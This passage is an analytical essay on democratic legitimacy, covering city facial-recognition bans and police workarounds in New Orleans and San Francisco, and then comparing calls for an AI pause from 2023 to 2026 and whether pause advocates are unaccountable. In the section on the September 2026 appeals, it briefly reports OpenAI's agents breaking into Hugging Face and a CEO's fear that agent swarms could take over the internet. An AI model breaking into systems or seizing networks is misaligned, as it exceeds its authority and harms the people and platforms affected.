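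Two council members, Eugene Green and Oliver Thomas, then proposed an ordinance to legalize live facial recognition. According to French (2025), in *New Orleans May Hand Its Police Live Facial Recognition Tech*, the ordinance would have let police use it to find missing people and to investigate 49 crimes, from murder to purse snatching. Police could have contracted with Project NOLA or used their own cameras. The draft barred them from using the data for immigration enforcement.

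That last promise was the proposal's weakest point because a new state law, Act 399, made it a felony for local officials to refuse requests for help from federal immigration agencies. An officer who obeyed the city's rule might therefore commit a state crime, although a federal court order limiting the police department's role in immigration enforcement still gave some protection. Council member JP Morrell said he would vote no for this reason. Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion* reported that the council postponed the vote several times and that Thomas, who was running for mayor, later withdrew the ordinance. His campaign said the ordinance needed further study.

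The arrangement continued after Kirkpatrick's pause. Lagarde told Michigan Public that he still sent police "unsolicited" tips when his cameras spotted someone they were looking for, and he told Axios that state police and federal agencies still received matches. In September 2025 he cut the city's police off from his ordinary camera feeds after footage of a homicide reached a television production company. He restored access after meeting with Kirkpatrick in November, but live face alerts stayed off, according to Biometric Update's *Project NOLA reopens network to New Orleans Police, LFR alerts still suspended*. A private operator over whom voters had no control was holding the police to account for misusing video.

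Emails that Matthew Wollenweber, a local privacy researcher, obtained through records requests suggest that officers did more than receive tips. In *New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law*, an ACLU article, Stanley (2026) reports that in November 2025 officers were still sending Lagarde photographs of suspects to find. The department dismissed Wollenweber's complaints, saying that asking Project NOLA to search did not count as using facial recognition. Stanley infers that the practice continued into 2026 but acknowledges having no proof, because the department had released no later records.

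In August 2026, *“AI-Powered” Surveillance Networks are Worse Than You Know*, an article in the magazine Current Affairs, described the camera network as still growing. The council has been more active on other police technology. That month it voted unanimously to require quarterly public reports on police drones, according to *New Orleans Adds Oversight as Police Drone Program Expands* (2026). On 31 August, after weeks of local opposition, the city said it would not apply for a federal policing grant that came with conditions on immigration enforcement. The city was short of money at the time, according to Ludwig's *Trump Wants “Model Cities” With High-Tech Police. New Orleans Just Said “No.”* (2026). The attempt to legalise live alerts has stalled, so the 2022 rules remain in place, but the public cannot reliably tell whether officers are obeying them.

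### Did the reversal discredit the ban?

A critic of the bans could say the 2022 vote showed that support for the first one had been shallow. Councillors passed it when crime was low, as Insurance Journal put it, and gave up much of it once residents were frightened. This criticism has some merit, because a ban that lasted only until the first serious rise in crime perhaps did not reflect a settled judgement about what police should be allowed to do.

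But the reversal is better evidence that voters stayed in charge of the law. New Orleans had elected its mayor and council in late 2021, between the two votes, so the people who loosened the ban had a more recent mandate than those who passed it. A council that could not undo its predecessor's decision would be less democratic. Councils rarely divide, so the 4–2 split also suggests a real contest. The reversal also left the city with more oversight than it had before the ban, when police used the software secretly and without any rules from the council. After 2022 they had a list of crimes for which they could use it, and critics could point to a specific ordinance when the live alerts came to light.

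More seriously, the police did not follow the council's rules. They hid their use of facial recognition before 2020 and broke the 2022 ordinance for about two years. Voters can replace a council that passes a bad law, but this does little good if officers secretly ignore the law. In both cases officials eventually faced questions, but the pressure in 2025 came from journalists and a researcher who filed many records requests, rather than from any check built into the ordinance.

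Lagarde argues that his network, Project NOLA, is more accountable than a city system would be, because hosts can unplug their cameras whenever they like. A bar owner can do that, but the people walking past the bar cannot. Stanley also says that members of Lagarde's family form a majority of the board, and that open-records laws do not cover the organisation as they would a public agency. Zac Shoulders, a visitor on Bourbon Street, told Michigan Public that a city could at least say, "Hey you voted us to be in this position". But Shoulders was from Houston and, like the city's many other tourists, could not vote in New Orleans.

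### Searches through other agencies

In May 2024 the Washington Post reported that police in two other cities, San Francisco and Austin, Texas, had got round their bans by sending photographs of suspects to neighbouring forces that were free to use facial recognition. San Francisco's police had asked for at least five searches since the 2019 ban, none of which produced a match. Austin's officers had received results from at least 13 searches, and some appeared to identify the suspect.

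The numbers are small, and they count only the requests that came to light. A San Francisco police spokesman told the Post that the requests had broken the ordinance and that the department had not authorised them. The department had reported the searches to the Board of Supervisors, but the city imposed no penalty, and Bovens treats sanctions as part of accountability.

Boston's ordinance tries to prevent this by forbidding officials to request a search, but it lets them act on a match that arrives unprompted. As New Orleans shows, an outside group that already knows whom the police want can send them "unsolicited" matches indefinitely without anyone making a formal request.

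Local police are also getting more opportunities to use facial recognition. *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* (Anderson, 2026) describes a plan by the Department of Homeland Security to give local police the software that its immigration agents use. A city ban could still forbid officers to open the app, but the city would have to know they had it to enforce the ban.

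### What San Francisco's voters changed

Proposition E, which Mayor London Breed put on San Francisco's March 2024 ballot, is a more direct test of public opinion than any council vote. About 54% of voters approved it. The measure made it easier for police to chase suspects by car and to use drones and public cameras, and it created the one-year trial period for new surveillance technology.

Campaigners' main aim in 2019 was to have the Board decide first, and the trial period reversed that order. The Bay Area poll that the ACLU of Northern California cited at the time had found strong support for putting the vote first. The poll covered a wider area and asked a different question, and Proposition E combined surveillance with car chases and police paperwork. Still, San Francisco's voters were clearly less attached to advance approval than the poll had implied.

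San Francisco voters did not vote on facial recognition itself, and the ban stayed in the city's code. Its survival may mean that voters supported it, or only that Mayor London Breed chose not to fight over it. A majority that wanted to give police more freedom had a chance to elect supervisors who would repeal the ban, but so far it has not been repealed.

### Residents who wanted more protection

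The police and some residents argue that bans neglect the people most exposed to crime. Green, who co-wrote the New Orleans proposal, told French that live recognition "can give safety and comfort to our residents", and cited two recent cases in which Project NOLA's cameras identified a suspect. Biometric Update's *New Orleans to vote on nation’s first real-time facial recognition policing program* reports that supporters also said the network helped find two escaped prisoners within minutes and respond to the New Year's Day attack in the French Quarter. Tim Blake, a bar owner who hosts one of the cameras, told Michigan Public, "I feel safer, my staff feels safer."

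The research on meetings gives this complaint some weight. Future victims cannot organise, and in Boston the case for solving more crimes came mostly from the police commissioner and a few councillors. But victims do not all want the same thing. Councillor Michael Flaherty, whose cousin was murdered, still voted for Boston's ban.

Campaigners at the ACLU of Louisiana said in 2022 that both the police and the ordinance's sponsors had admitted there was no evidence that bringing back facial recognition would reduce violence. This is a good answer to Cantrell's promise of greater public safety, but a weaker one to a family that wants a particular killer caught, because a tool can help solve cases without lowering the murder rate. Green's examples are individual successes chosen by a supporter, with no count of how many alerts were wrong or produced no useful leads.

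Campaigners also point out that the people who most need protection from crime may need protection from the software too. Agaro cites government tests that found more false matches for Black and Asian faces, which matters in New Orleans, where most residents are Black. Randal Reid, a Black man from Georgia, spent nearly a week in jail after facial recognition wrongly linked him to a crime in Louisiana, a state he had never visited. *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms* (Guariglia, 2025) states EFF's view that the technology is too dangerous for police to use even if it is fully accurate. A resident who has lost a relative to violence could reasonably disagree, and data on error rates would not settle the disagreement.

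Immigrants have a different reason to worry. Edith Romero, an organiser with Eye on Surveillance and an immigrants' group, told French that approving live recognition would be "catastrophic" because federal agents could use it to find people. Many of those most at risk cannot vote in New Orleans or Boston, but they can speak at public hearings, and the Student Immigrant Movement belonged to the coalition behind Boston's ban.

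## Who has called for an AI pause, and what did they ask for?

Campaigners for city bans petitioned councils that had the power to enact them, but people who want to stop or slow AI have no such body to petition, because no single government controls all the leading developers. Since 2023 they have addressed AI companies, governments, the UN Security Council and the companies' own researchers. Signatories in 2023 wanted a six-month stop, signatories in 2025 wanted a prohibition with conditions for lifting it, and the company leaders who spoke up in September 2026 wanted progress to slow but not stop. News reports tend to call all of these "pauses", so it helps to read the original wording.

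### The March 2023 letter

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from new technologies, issued a letter dated 22 March 2023. The signatories asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and set no maximum. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and to include "all key actors". If the laboratories did not act quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a pause.

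The Future of Life Institute presented its request as narrow. Its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023), published nine days later, said the pause would affect "a very small pool of actors" and would not affect other AI research or existing products.

The GPT-4 threshold was vague because there was no agreed scale for how powerful a model is. Staff suggested using training computation as a proxy, so that a pause could cover training runs above some limit. They didn't propose a limit, and OpenAI had not published how much computation GPT-4 had used. Whoever enforced the pause would have had to set the limit, and in doing so decide which companies had to stop.

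Under the plan, laboratories and independent experts would jointly write safety protocols during the pause, and "independent outside experts" would audit and oversee them. Systems that followed the protocols were supposed to be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Staff conceded in the FAQs that this would take longer than six months, but did not explain who would choose the experts or who would decide that a system had met the standard.

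The signatories asked whether to automate away all jobs or risk losing control of civilisation, and wrote in the letter's best-known line that "such decisions must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders." The natural reading is that elected people should make these decisions. Some of the letter's requests fit that reading, such as new regulatory authorities and legal liability for harm caused by AI, which generally need legislation. But laboratories and experts would have written the protocols for restarting, and the public had no stated role. The letter's central sentence would allow powerful systems "only once we are confident that their effects will be positive", without defining "we".

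The institute's favourite precedent was the Asilomar conference of 1975. Scientists had halted some experiments on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, and at Asilomar they worked out safety rules with government experts. Because the researchers mostly restrained themselves, the conference is a good precedent for a voluntary pause but offers little guidance on how voters could impose one.

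### Collecting and checking the signatures

The institute's staff wrote the letter after consulting the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several non-profits. The other signatories did not help draft it and learned of it only when the institute asked them to sign. *Why They're Worried* (2023), Struckman and Kupiec's study of the early signatories, reports that the institute had approached hundreds of researchers and industry figures weeks before publication.

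Kahn (2023), writing in Fortune on 29 March, counted more than 1,100 signatories, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The institute's list of prominent signatories is mostly academics and executives, but it also includes authors such as Yuval Noah Harari. Three signatories on the list worked as research scientists at DeepMind, one of the laboratories the letter addressed. The list includes no sitting elected officials; the closest is Andrew Yang, who ran for US president in 2020.

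The signature checks failed at first. Someone shared the letter on social media before its release, and people maliciously added the names of others who had not signed. The institute then improved its process and vouched for the names at the top of the list.

The signature totals also differ. A copy of the letter from 5 May shows 27,565 signatures, while Struckman and Kupiec put the number at over 50,000 within two months. Perhaps the institute had received many names that it had not yet checked. About 67,000 people voted in Boston's low-turnout council election of 2019, although signatures and ballots serve different purposes. The letter drew an impressive number of signatures for a petition, but the signers were a tiny share of the people whom advanced AI might affect.

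No leading laboratory announced a pause and no government imposed the moratorium, but the letter received a great deal of attention. In the same week, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, whose president had signed it, asked the US Federal Trade Commission to stop new GPT releases. UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency, called on governments to adopt a framework for AI ethics, and the institute claimed some credit for this.

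### Did the signatories want a pause?

Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec began their study as a course project while they were students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They emailed 143 early signatories, made up of the first hundred with public email addresses and nearly all those from MIT, whose inboxes they could be sure of reaching. They requested half-hour interviews and offered two online forms to people with less time. They received 37 contributions and spoke with 21 signatories.

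Almost none of the interviewees had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, doubted that any signatory had expected one. It is less clear how many wanted one. Many liked the idea, and Peter Reiner, a professor of neuroethics, thought it would be wise to "give everybody a chance to breathe a bit." James Koppel went beyond the letter and opposed building anything more powerful than GPT-4. But more than a few doubted that six months was realistic or even the right request.

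Some signatories disagreed with much more than the timetable. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist who is on the institute's prominent list, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. One anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter. A large majority did not expect the apocalyptic outcomes that parts of the letter warn about.

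Struckman and Kupiec found that people had signed the letter mainly to get the attention of developers, regulators or the public. Reiner believed it gave companies "some cover" for being cautious, and suspected that they had slowed down a little, though he admitted nobody could know. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, focused on governments. "A thousand signatures won't make a difference," he said. "Regulators will." Everyone they heard from thought AI was developing too fast, and nobody thought the free market alone could be trusted with it.

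The sample is small and leans towards MIT. About a quarter of the people emailed replied, and those who felt strongly or uneasy about having signed may have been more willing to talk. The institute had also personally recruited many early signatories, so their views may not resemble those of the thousands who signed online later.

Still, the interviews are enough to show that signatories, who could not amend the letter, signed if they agreed with its general direction, so their signatures were not votes for its terms. Boston's councillors could amend their ban and did. San Francisco's supervisors voted on a package, but anyone who voted for it was responsible for all of it afterwards, whereas Vardi could sign the letter and disown nearly all of it.

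### The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a one-sentence statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The prohibition would remain until most scientists agree that developers can build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until the project also has "strong public buy-in".

The threshold had moved from an existing product to a capability that no company had yet achieved. This made the demand easier to support, because nobody had to give up a current chatbot. It would also be harder to enforce, because companies build more capable models in steps, and a regulator would have to decide at which step ordinary research becomes the development of superintelligence. The statement also has no six-month term and no named addressee, although a prohibition presumably needs governments to enforce it.

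Giving the public a say over when the stop ends was the most important change for democratic legitimacy. Under the two conditions, the prohibition could be lifted only once scientists no longer thought superintelligence unsafe and the public agreed to lift it, so each group has a veto. A strict democrat might object to the scientists' veto because nobody elects them. Someone more worried about catastrophe might object that public enthusiasm could weaken the scientists' resolve.

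The statement doesn't say how to measure either condition. Public buy-in could mean a referendum, a vote in a legislature or a run of favourable opinion polls, in one country or in all of them. The blogger thezvi reported in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that the institute's own polling found 64% agreement with the statement and 5% support for the status quo. An advocacy group's poll is not ideal evidence, but it at least tries to find out what the whole public thinks, which a list of signatures can't do.

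Stuart Russell remarked that the statement was not a moratorium in the usual sense. His remark makes sense if a moratorium is a break after which work resumes by default. The proposed prohibition would instead remain until stated conditions were met, much as a new drug stays off the market until its maker shows that it is safe. If a moratorium can also be a ban that ends on such conditions, the statement is a call for one, though it uses the word "prohibition".

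The institute advertised support from scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists, and tens of thousands of people signed. They included Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and Prince Harry. This political mix makes the statement hard to dismiss as the project of one party or profession. However, the signers did not represent their admirers, just as the professors who signed in 2023 did not represent other professors.

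### Anthropic and the option to pause

AI companies began publishing their own texts in 2026. In June, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an article by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark on AI that could design its own successors. Some headlines presented it as a plain call for a global pause, including SiliconANGLE's (2026), although the report itself quoted the article's more careful wording.

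In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Favaro and Clark wrote that the world would benefit from having "the option to slow or temporarily pause" the most advanced AI development, which is different from calling for a pause. They described systems that would let developers check whether their rivals had really stopped. If such systems existed, they wrote, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

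Anthropic's pause depended on two things that had not happened: someone had to invent reliable verification, and its competitors had to stop too. Even if both happened, "we expect that we would" is a forecast of the company's behaviour, not a promise. The Irish Times (2026) reflected these conditions better than most coverage, with a headline about a plan to pause if society struggles to manage the technology. Fortune (2026) also included a condition, reporting that Anthropic advocated a pause "but only if" several well-resourced laboratories in several countries agreed to stop. That slightly overstates Anthropic's position, because Favaro and Clark listed this as a requirement for any meaningful pause and did not ask for one to begin.

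Favaro and Clark were cautious because, although a company could stop alone immediately, they thought this would mostly change who was in the lead. If the least careful developers caught up during a slowdown, everyone could be less safe. Training runs are also far easier to hide than missile silos, and a developer that secretly carried on could gain the lead. They cited the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as proof that rivals can verify restraint, but noted that such arrangements took decades to build.

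Favaro and Clark wrote that a credible pause must specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates," but they openly left these questions unanswered. They argued that people outside AI companies should be involved, and promised to organise conversations with policymakers, researchers, civil society and other companies. Anthropic would remain free to ignore whatever it heard in these consultations.

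### From the staff to the Security Council

According to Begeek's *La grande alerte venue de l’intérieur de l’industrie de l’IA* (2026), more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Google, Meta and other AI companies made a blunter request the next month. They signed a petition asking the United States to deliberately slow the pace of AI development. Unlike the 2023 signatories, they addressed a government first.

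On 12 September their employers joined the call. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." He added that progress would still seem fast. He wanted development to slow, without stopping, so that risk prevention had time to keep up.

Over the summer, OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* that Amodei worried a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the same access as employees, so they could check safety procedures and report incidents, and urged other companies to do the same. He also wanted democratic countries to agree on safety standards and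 then coordinate with authoritarian ones. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed and promised evaluators the same access. Musk wrote that "Dario is right". Berkowitz's follow-up article, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026), reported that the four biggest laboratories had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

Anthropic's policy chief, Sarah Heck, called for a national law that would require testing of the most advanced models and let the government block unsafe ones. Of the requests, this one would have mattered most to voters, because it would give officials answerable to an elected government the power to refuse a company permission. The voluntary measures leave each company to decide how much to slow down and when to speed up again.

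Amodei and Altman repeated their appeal to the UN Security Council on 23 September, but neither asked it to order a pause. Amodei wanted countries to agree not to let AI build biological weapons, to work out how to verify what models can do, and to set common standards for testing, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). Altman asked for international standards, fast reporting of incidents, and secure channels for governments and companies to share information about them.

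Altman also nearly repeated the 2023 complaint about people like himself. ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) quotes him telling the Council that "the most important decisions cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone." He wanted democratic processes and accountable governments to shape them. Both men said their companies would slow down when safety required it, but both companies had released new models since the appeals of 12 September. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the same meeting that worries about control were "not a reason to pause".

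### Bengio's letter to the researchers

Yoshua Bengio helped with the 2023 letter and briefed the Security Council in 2026. He then wrote an open letter to "the researchers I trained and the ones who trained on my work", which the news site Transformer published on 8 October (Bengio, 2026). "We need to slow down," he wrote, adding that no level of risk of catastrophe was acceptable. He said researchers who truly prioritised safety should leave the companies building the most advanced AI.

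Bengio acknowledged that there were real reasons to stay at the companies, especially insiders' access to information and resources. But he argued that safety work there was not slowing the race enough, because it sometimes conflicted with the companies' main goal of getting the next model out more easily. He also rejected the argument that America must beat China, or that one company must beat another, and did not expect governments to regulate in time.

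Bengio's call for researchers to resign needs much less democratic authority than the other requests. Researchers are free to resign, and he was not asking anyone to impose rules on people who disagreed with him. If enough researchers left, they could delay AI for everyone without a vote, but any large strike can also affect people who had no vote on it. Bengio had an interest in the outcome. His non-profit, LawZero, had just received commitments of more than $200 million from Canada and Germany, and he told readers that it lacked "time, and people like you."

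Five days later, Nichols (2026) reported in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* that Bengio had signed another letter, which called for an international regulator and for companies' AI breaches to be made public. A regulator could order a pause, but asking for a regulator is a different demand that opponents of a pause can support.

### The terms compared

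The calls differ most in how each pause or slowdown would end. A government that imposed the 2023 moratorium could presumably lift it. The institute did not say who would judge whether its 2025 conditions had been met. The slowdown of September 2026 would be the easiest to reverse, because the companies could speed up again.

| Author and date | Addressee | Threshold | Duration | Who would end it | Role for the public |
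|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, March 2023 | Laboratories, then governments | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | Not specified; laboratories and experts would write the safety protocols | None specified |
| Future of Life Institute, October 2025 | Not named | Superintelligence | Until both conditions hold | Not specified; scientists and the public each have a veto | Strong buy-in before the prohibition ends |
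| Anthropic, June 2026 | Other developers, governments and researchers | The most advanced AI | Temporary, with no length given | Left open | A part in the discussion |
| Amodei and Altman, September 2026 | AI companies, then governments and the UN | The pace of improvement, not a fixed level | Long enough for risk prevention to keep up | The companies, unless governments set binding rules | Indirect, through accountable governments |
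| Bengio, October 2026 | Researchers at the leading companies | Work at those companies | Up to each researcher | Each researcher | Not part of the request |

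## Are pause advocates unaccountable technocrats?

None of the people who wrote these appeals could have enforced them, but critics have often treated them as would-be rulers. Axbom, in *Why that open letter urging an AI development pause is problematic*, traced the 2023 letter's focus to "the technocrats within the longtermist movement". Longtermists hold that the effects of present choices on the far future matter enormously, perhaps more than anything else. Set out as an argument, the charge runs like this:

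1. A pause would bind everyone.
2. Voters did not elect the people calling for it and cannot remove them.
3. Their case rests on judgements that the public cannot check.
4. Therefore they have no right to impose it.

Different critics have supplied different parts of this argument, and several of them were not writing about a pause.

### Where the charge comes from

Some of the first objections came from researchers whose work the 2023 signatories had cited, including *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), a paper about the harms of large language models. Its co-authors include Emily Bender, Margaret Mitchell and Timnit Gebru, who also worked on *Gender Shades*. They published a formal reply on 31 March 2023, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell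 objected to a narrative "that benefits the supporters of FLI", the Future of Life Institute, and said that ignoring present harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have." She was objecting to a small group choosing which dangers everyone else should worry about.

The fullest criticism of unrepresentative experts is older than the pause letters. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer, who worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Luke Kemp, who worked at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, examined their own field, the study of human extinction and global catastrophe. They argued that the field's most influential writing combined three uncommon beliefs: transhumanism, which sees value in humans becoming something more than human; total utilitarianism, which aims at the greatest total well-being; and a strong form of longtermism.

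Their evidence that these beliefs are uncommon is patchy but suggestive. In one survey, under a quarter of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. When a transhumanist association surveyed its members in 2007, 90% of the 760 who replied were men. Cremer and Kemp accepted that an unrepresentative view can be correct, but they thought that tying the study of humanity's survival to such a minority was "undemocratic and philosophically tenuous."

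Much of the complaint about judgements that nobody can check also comes from Cremer and Kemp. The philosopher Toby Ord had put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at one in six. Cremer and Kemp replied that it was unclear how anyone could assess the accuracy of such a figure, and that putting a number on a personal judgement makes it look scientific to lay people.

The philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, disputed what counts as relevant expertise. *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science*, a notice from Lazar's research group, says their 2023 article in *Science* argued against a narrow technical approach to AI safety and for one that includes the social systems around the technology. *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* (Albergotti, 2024) quotes their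 warning that people use unchecked technologies to gain power and money, to the detriment of "human rights, social justice, and democracy." If they are right, computer scientists cannot define safety for everyone else. According to the Stanford Center for Ethics in Society, a workshop that Lazar helped to organise concluded that much work on AI safety leaves out community advocacy groups, which may know things that the researchers do not.

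Milton Mueller's Internet Governance Project, a research group on internet policy, objected to the power states would need to enforce a pause, rather than to the advocates being unelected. Responding to Anthropic's June article, the Internet Governance Project (2026) wrote that a moratorium would need every government and every computer firm to comply, and that if it worked, it would involve "systematic surveillance and control of ICT [information and communication technology] capabilities worldwide".

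### Whom would a pause bind?

A pause would affect nearly everyone, but the one proposed in 2023 would have restricted only a few companies. A schoolteacher, for example, would have had no new legal duty, but she might have lost a useful product or gained some safety. Under the all-affected principle, either effect would give her a claim to a say in the decision. Most industrial regulation works the same way. For example, an emissions limit on a chemical plant binds only the plant's owner but affects everyone who lives nearby.

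To enforce a pause, governments that didn't trust one another's reports might inspect data centres, track advanced chips or demand to know who rents large amounts of computing power. The rules would then bind chipmakers, cloud companies and their customers too. The Internet Governance Project is right that a pause with worldwide inspection is a much larger exercise of power than a six-month stop at a few laboratories, although inspecting big data centres wouldn't necessarily require watching ordinary users.

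In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp feared that talk of extinction would help governments justify emergency powers. They pointed out that the United States adopted the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and that fear of sudden nuclear war led the country to let the president alone order a nuclear attack. But quoting this warning against pause advocates leaves out part of the paper's argument. Cremer and Kemp also criticised existential risk scholars for neglecting bans and moratoria, and for recommending research into safer AI where delay might have reduced the danger more. As evidence that states can restrain a technology, they cited a 1976 treaty against the military use of weather modification.

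### Being right and being in charge

In *Democratic Authority*, the philosopher David Estlund (2007) calls the central mistake of technocracy the expert/boss fallacy. The fallacy is to move from "she knows best what we should do" to "she may make us do it", and Estlund replies to the expert, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?"

Estlund defines authority as the moral power to require or forbid actions through commands. He calls a state's commands legitimate if the process that produced them makes it morally acceptable to issue and enforce them. Knowledge alone creates neither authority nor legitimacy. A doctor's training is a good reason to take her advice, but her right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. Most people have never consented to their government, so political authority needs some other basis.

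Estlund proposes that a justification for coercion must be acceptable to a wide range of reasonable people, including many who are mistaken. In 2006, he applied this test to economists while debating Bryan Caplan in the online magazine Cato Unbound about whether economists should have more political power. He wrote that even if Catholics are right about what the law should be, that does not make them legitimate bosses over everyone else, and that the same goes for economists. He suspected that no group's claim to superior political knowledge would pass the test.

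Being right about the danger from AI would not entitle Yoshua Bengio to order OpenAI to stop a training run. An institute that tried to do so because of its expertise would commit the fallacy Estlund describes, which is to infer a right to command from knowledge. But Bengio asked researchers to resign and governments to regulate, and he left the decision to them. People who warn, petition or testify are not claiming a right to command, and their lack of a mandate is no reason to think their warning is false.

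Estlund's theory even gives experts a role. He argues that people want a decision procedure to have some tendency to get things right, as well as to be fair. If only fairness mattered, a coin flip would do as well as a vote. His model is the jury trial, where a verdict binds the jailer even when it is mistaken, partly because evidence, cross-examination and deliberation make correct verdicts more likely.

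By the same reasoning, a legislature that heard both sides and voted against a pause would have decided legitimately, even if the scientists later proved right. If it voted for a pause, the companies would have had a duty to stop even if the scientists proved wrong. Both conclusions assume that the legislature had good evidence. If experts kept quiet because nobody had elected them, its decision would be worse and no more democratic.

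### What the public can check

The complaint about uncheckable judgements fits some parts of the case for a pause much better than others. Neither voters nor other specialists can verify a one-in-six chance of catastrophe. In 2023 the experts also disagreed about basic matters, which left people outside the field with little to go on except credentials. Bender called some of the letter's claims "unhinged", while Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, whose work the letter also cited, stood by it.

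Part of the case for a pause now rests on events rather than forecasts. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, people could ask what the agents had done and which safeguards had failed. The Internet Governance Project also cited events, observing that three years after the letter humans were still around and US unemployment was only 4.3%. This is a fair reply to anyone who predicted disaster by 2026, but it is weak evidence about the next generation of systems, because the worry was always about systems more powerful than existing ones.

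Unelected advocates can also make claims that officials are able to check. Rubenstein (2014), in *The Misuse of Power, Not Bad Representation*, gives an example from Ghana. In 2011 Oxfam and three Ghanaian organisations reported that the national health insurance scheme might effectively cover as little as 18% of the population, when the authority running it had implied 62%. The authority accused Oxfam of trying to "tarnish a home grown African initiative". It later changed its counting method and arrived at a much lower figure. Oxfam's lack of a mandate did not affect whether the number was right, and Ghana's officials controlled the scheme throughout.

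Pause advocates make a stronger case when they publish a test that their opponents can repeat than when they ask people to accept a probability because of who produced it.

### Influence without office

Petitioners do not rule, but they can have considerable power, as Rubenstein's other example shows. In 2010 Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, one section of which required companies to show that minerals in their products had not contributed to the conflict in the Democratic Republic of Congo. Two campaign groups, Enough and Global Witness, wrote that section with the campaigner John Prendergast. Critics predicted that mining companies would move elsewhere and leave tens of thousands of Congolese miners without work. Rubenstein judges that this largely happened, though Enough disagreed.

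Congress made the decision, so formally the campaigners only advised. But Congolese miners could not vote in American elections, and the critic Laura Seay complained that legislators had let Enough choose most of the witnesses for their hearings. Rubenstein concludes that such groups hold "quasi-governmental power" and that we should mainly ask them not to misuse it.

Cremer and Kemp gave a similar answer to the objection that they were attacking scholars, who don't make decisions. They wrote that existential risk scholars were rapidly and intentionally gaining influence. The UN Secretary-General had used the field's language in a major report, Boris Johnson had referred to Ord while prime minister, and a think tank was passing the field's policy advice to the British government.

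In the United States, critics focused on staff. Fortune (2023) cited a Politico investigation that found Open Philanthropy, a funder founded by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that the Horizon Institute for Public Service trained fellows and helped them find placements.

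Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog, called this "a conflict of interest" because the fellows might write laws in which their funder had a stake. Horizon replied that the programme was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals" and that it did not screen applicants for ideology, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

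A fellow in a senator's office works for someone voters can remove, and the senator can ignore the fellow's memo, so an elected official still makes the decision. But the donor who funds the fellow helps shape what the senator hears, and groups that can't afford to supply free staff have no equivalent way to do this. Stretton's criticism is a good argument for disclosure and for Congress paying for its own expertise.

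The episode is rather odd evidence against pause advocates, though. The critics in Politico's story feared that talk of long-term risk would distract Congress from rules that would restrain technology companies immediately, which would spare the companies from regulation rather than force a pause on them.

### Who can speak for humanity?

Anyone who signs a letter in a personal capacity needs no constituency, but pause advocates often claim to represent other people. In the 2023 letter, reproduced in Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023), the signatories asked whether "we" should "risk loss of control of our civilization". Other advocates say they are defending humanity or future generations.

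The political theorist Michael Saward has helped to make the concept of representation less dependent on elections. In *Governance and the transformation of political representation* he writes that the legitimacy of policies and actors rests mainly on how far they legitimately represent, or can successfully claim to represent, some group or set of interests. Seen this way, a member of parliament and a campaigner both claim to represent others, and an election is one especially clear way of testing that claim.

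Montanaro's *Who Elected Oxfam?* sets out conditions for judging such claims. The title comes from a 2000 Economist article that called influential protest groups "unelected, unaccountable and very often unrepresentative". Montanaro takes the complaint seriously but doesn't think it settles the question. A self-appointed representative is someone who claims to act for others outside any elected office, and whose claim the relevant decision-makers accept. Martin Luther King is one of Montanaro's examples. His congregation and fellow activists encouraged him to lead, but he also represented Black Americans far beyond those groups, who had never voted for him.

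Self-appointed representatives can improve a democracy when they speak for people who are affected by a decision but have little political weight, but they may undermine it when they speak for people existing institutions already serve well. Montanaro also sees a risk that they will come to feel a duty to their donors rather than to the people they claim to represent.

By these standards pause advocates have a mixed record. Future people cannot vote, and foreigners cannot vote on American AI policy, so they depend on volunteers to speak for them. But it is easy to claim to speak for humanity, because humanity cannot object. The Student Immigrant Movement in Boston could have disowned a bad spokesperson, but people born in 2100 have no way to disown a pause advocate such as Elon Musk.

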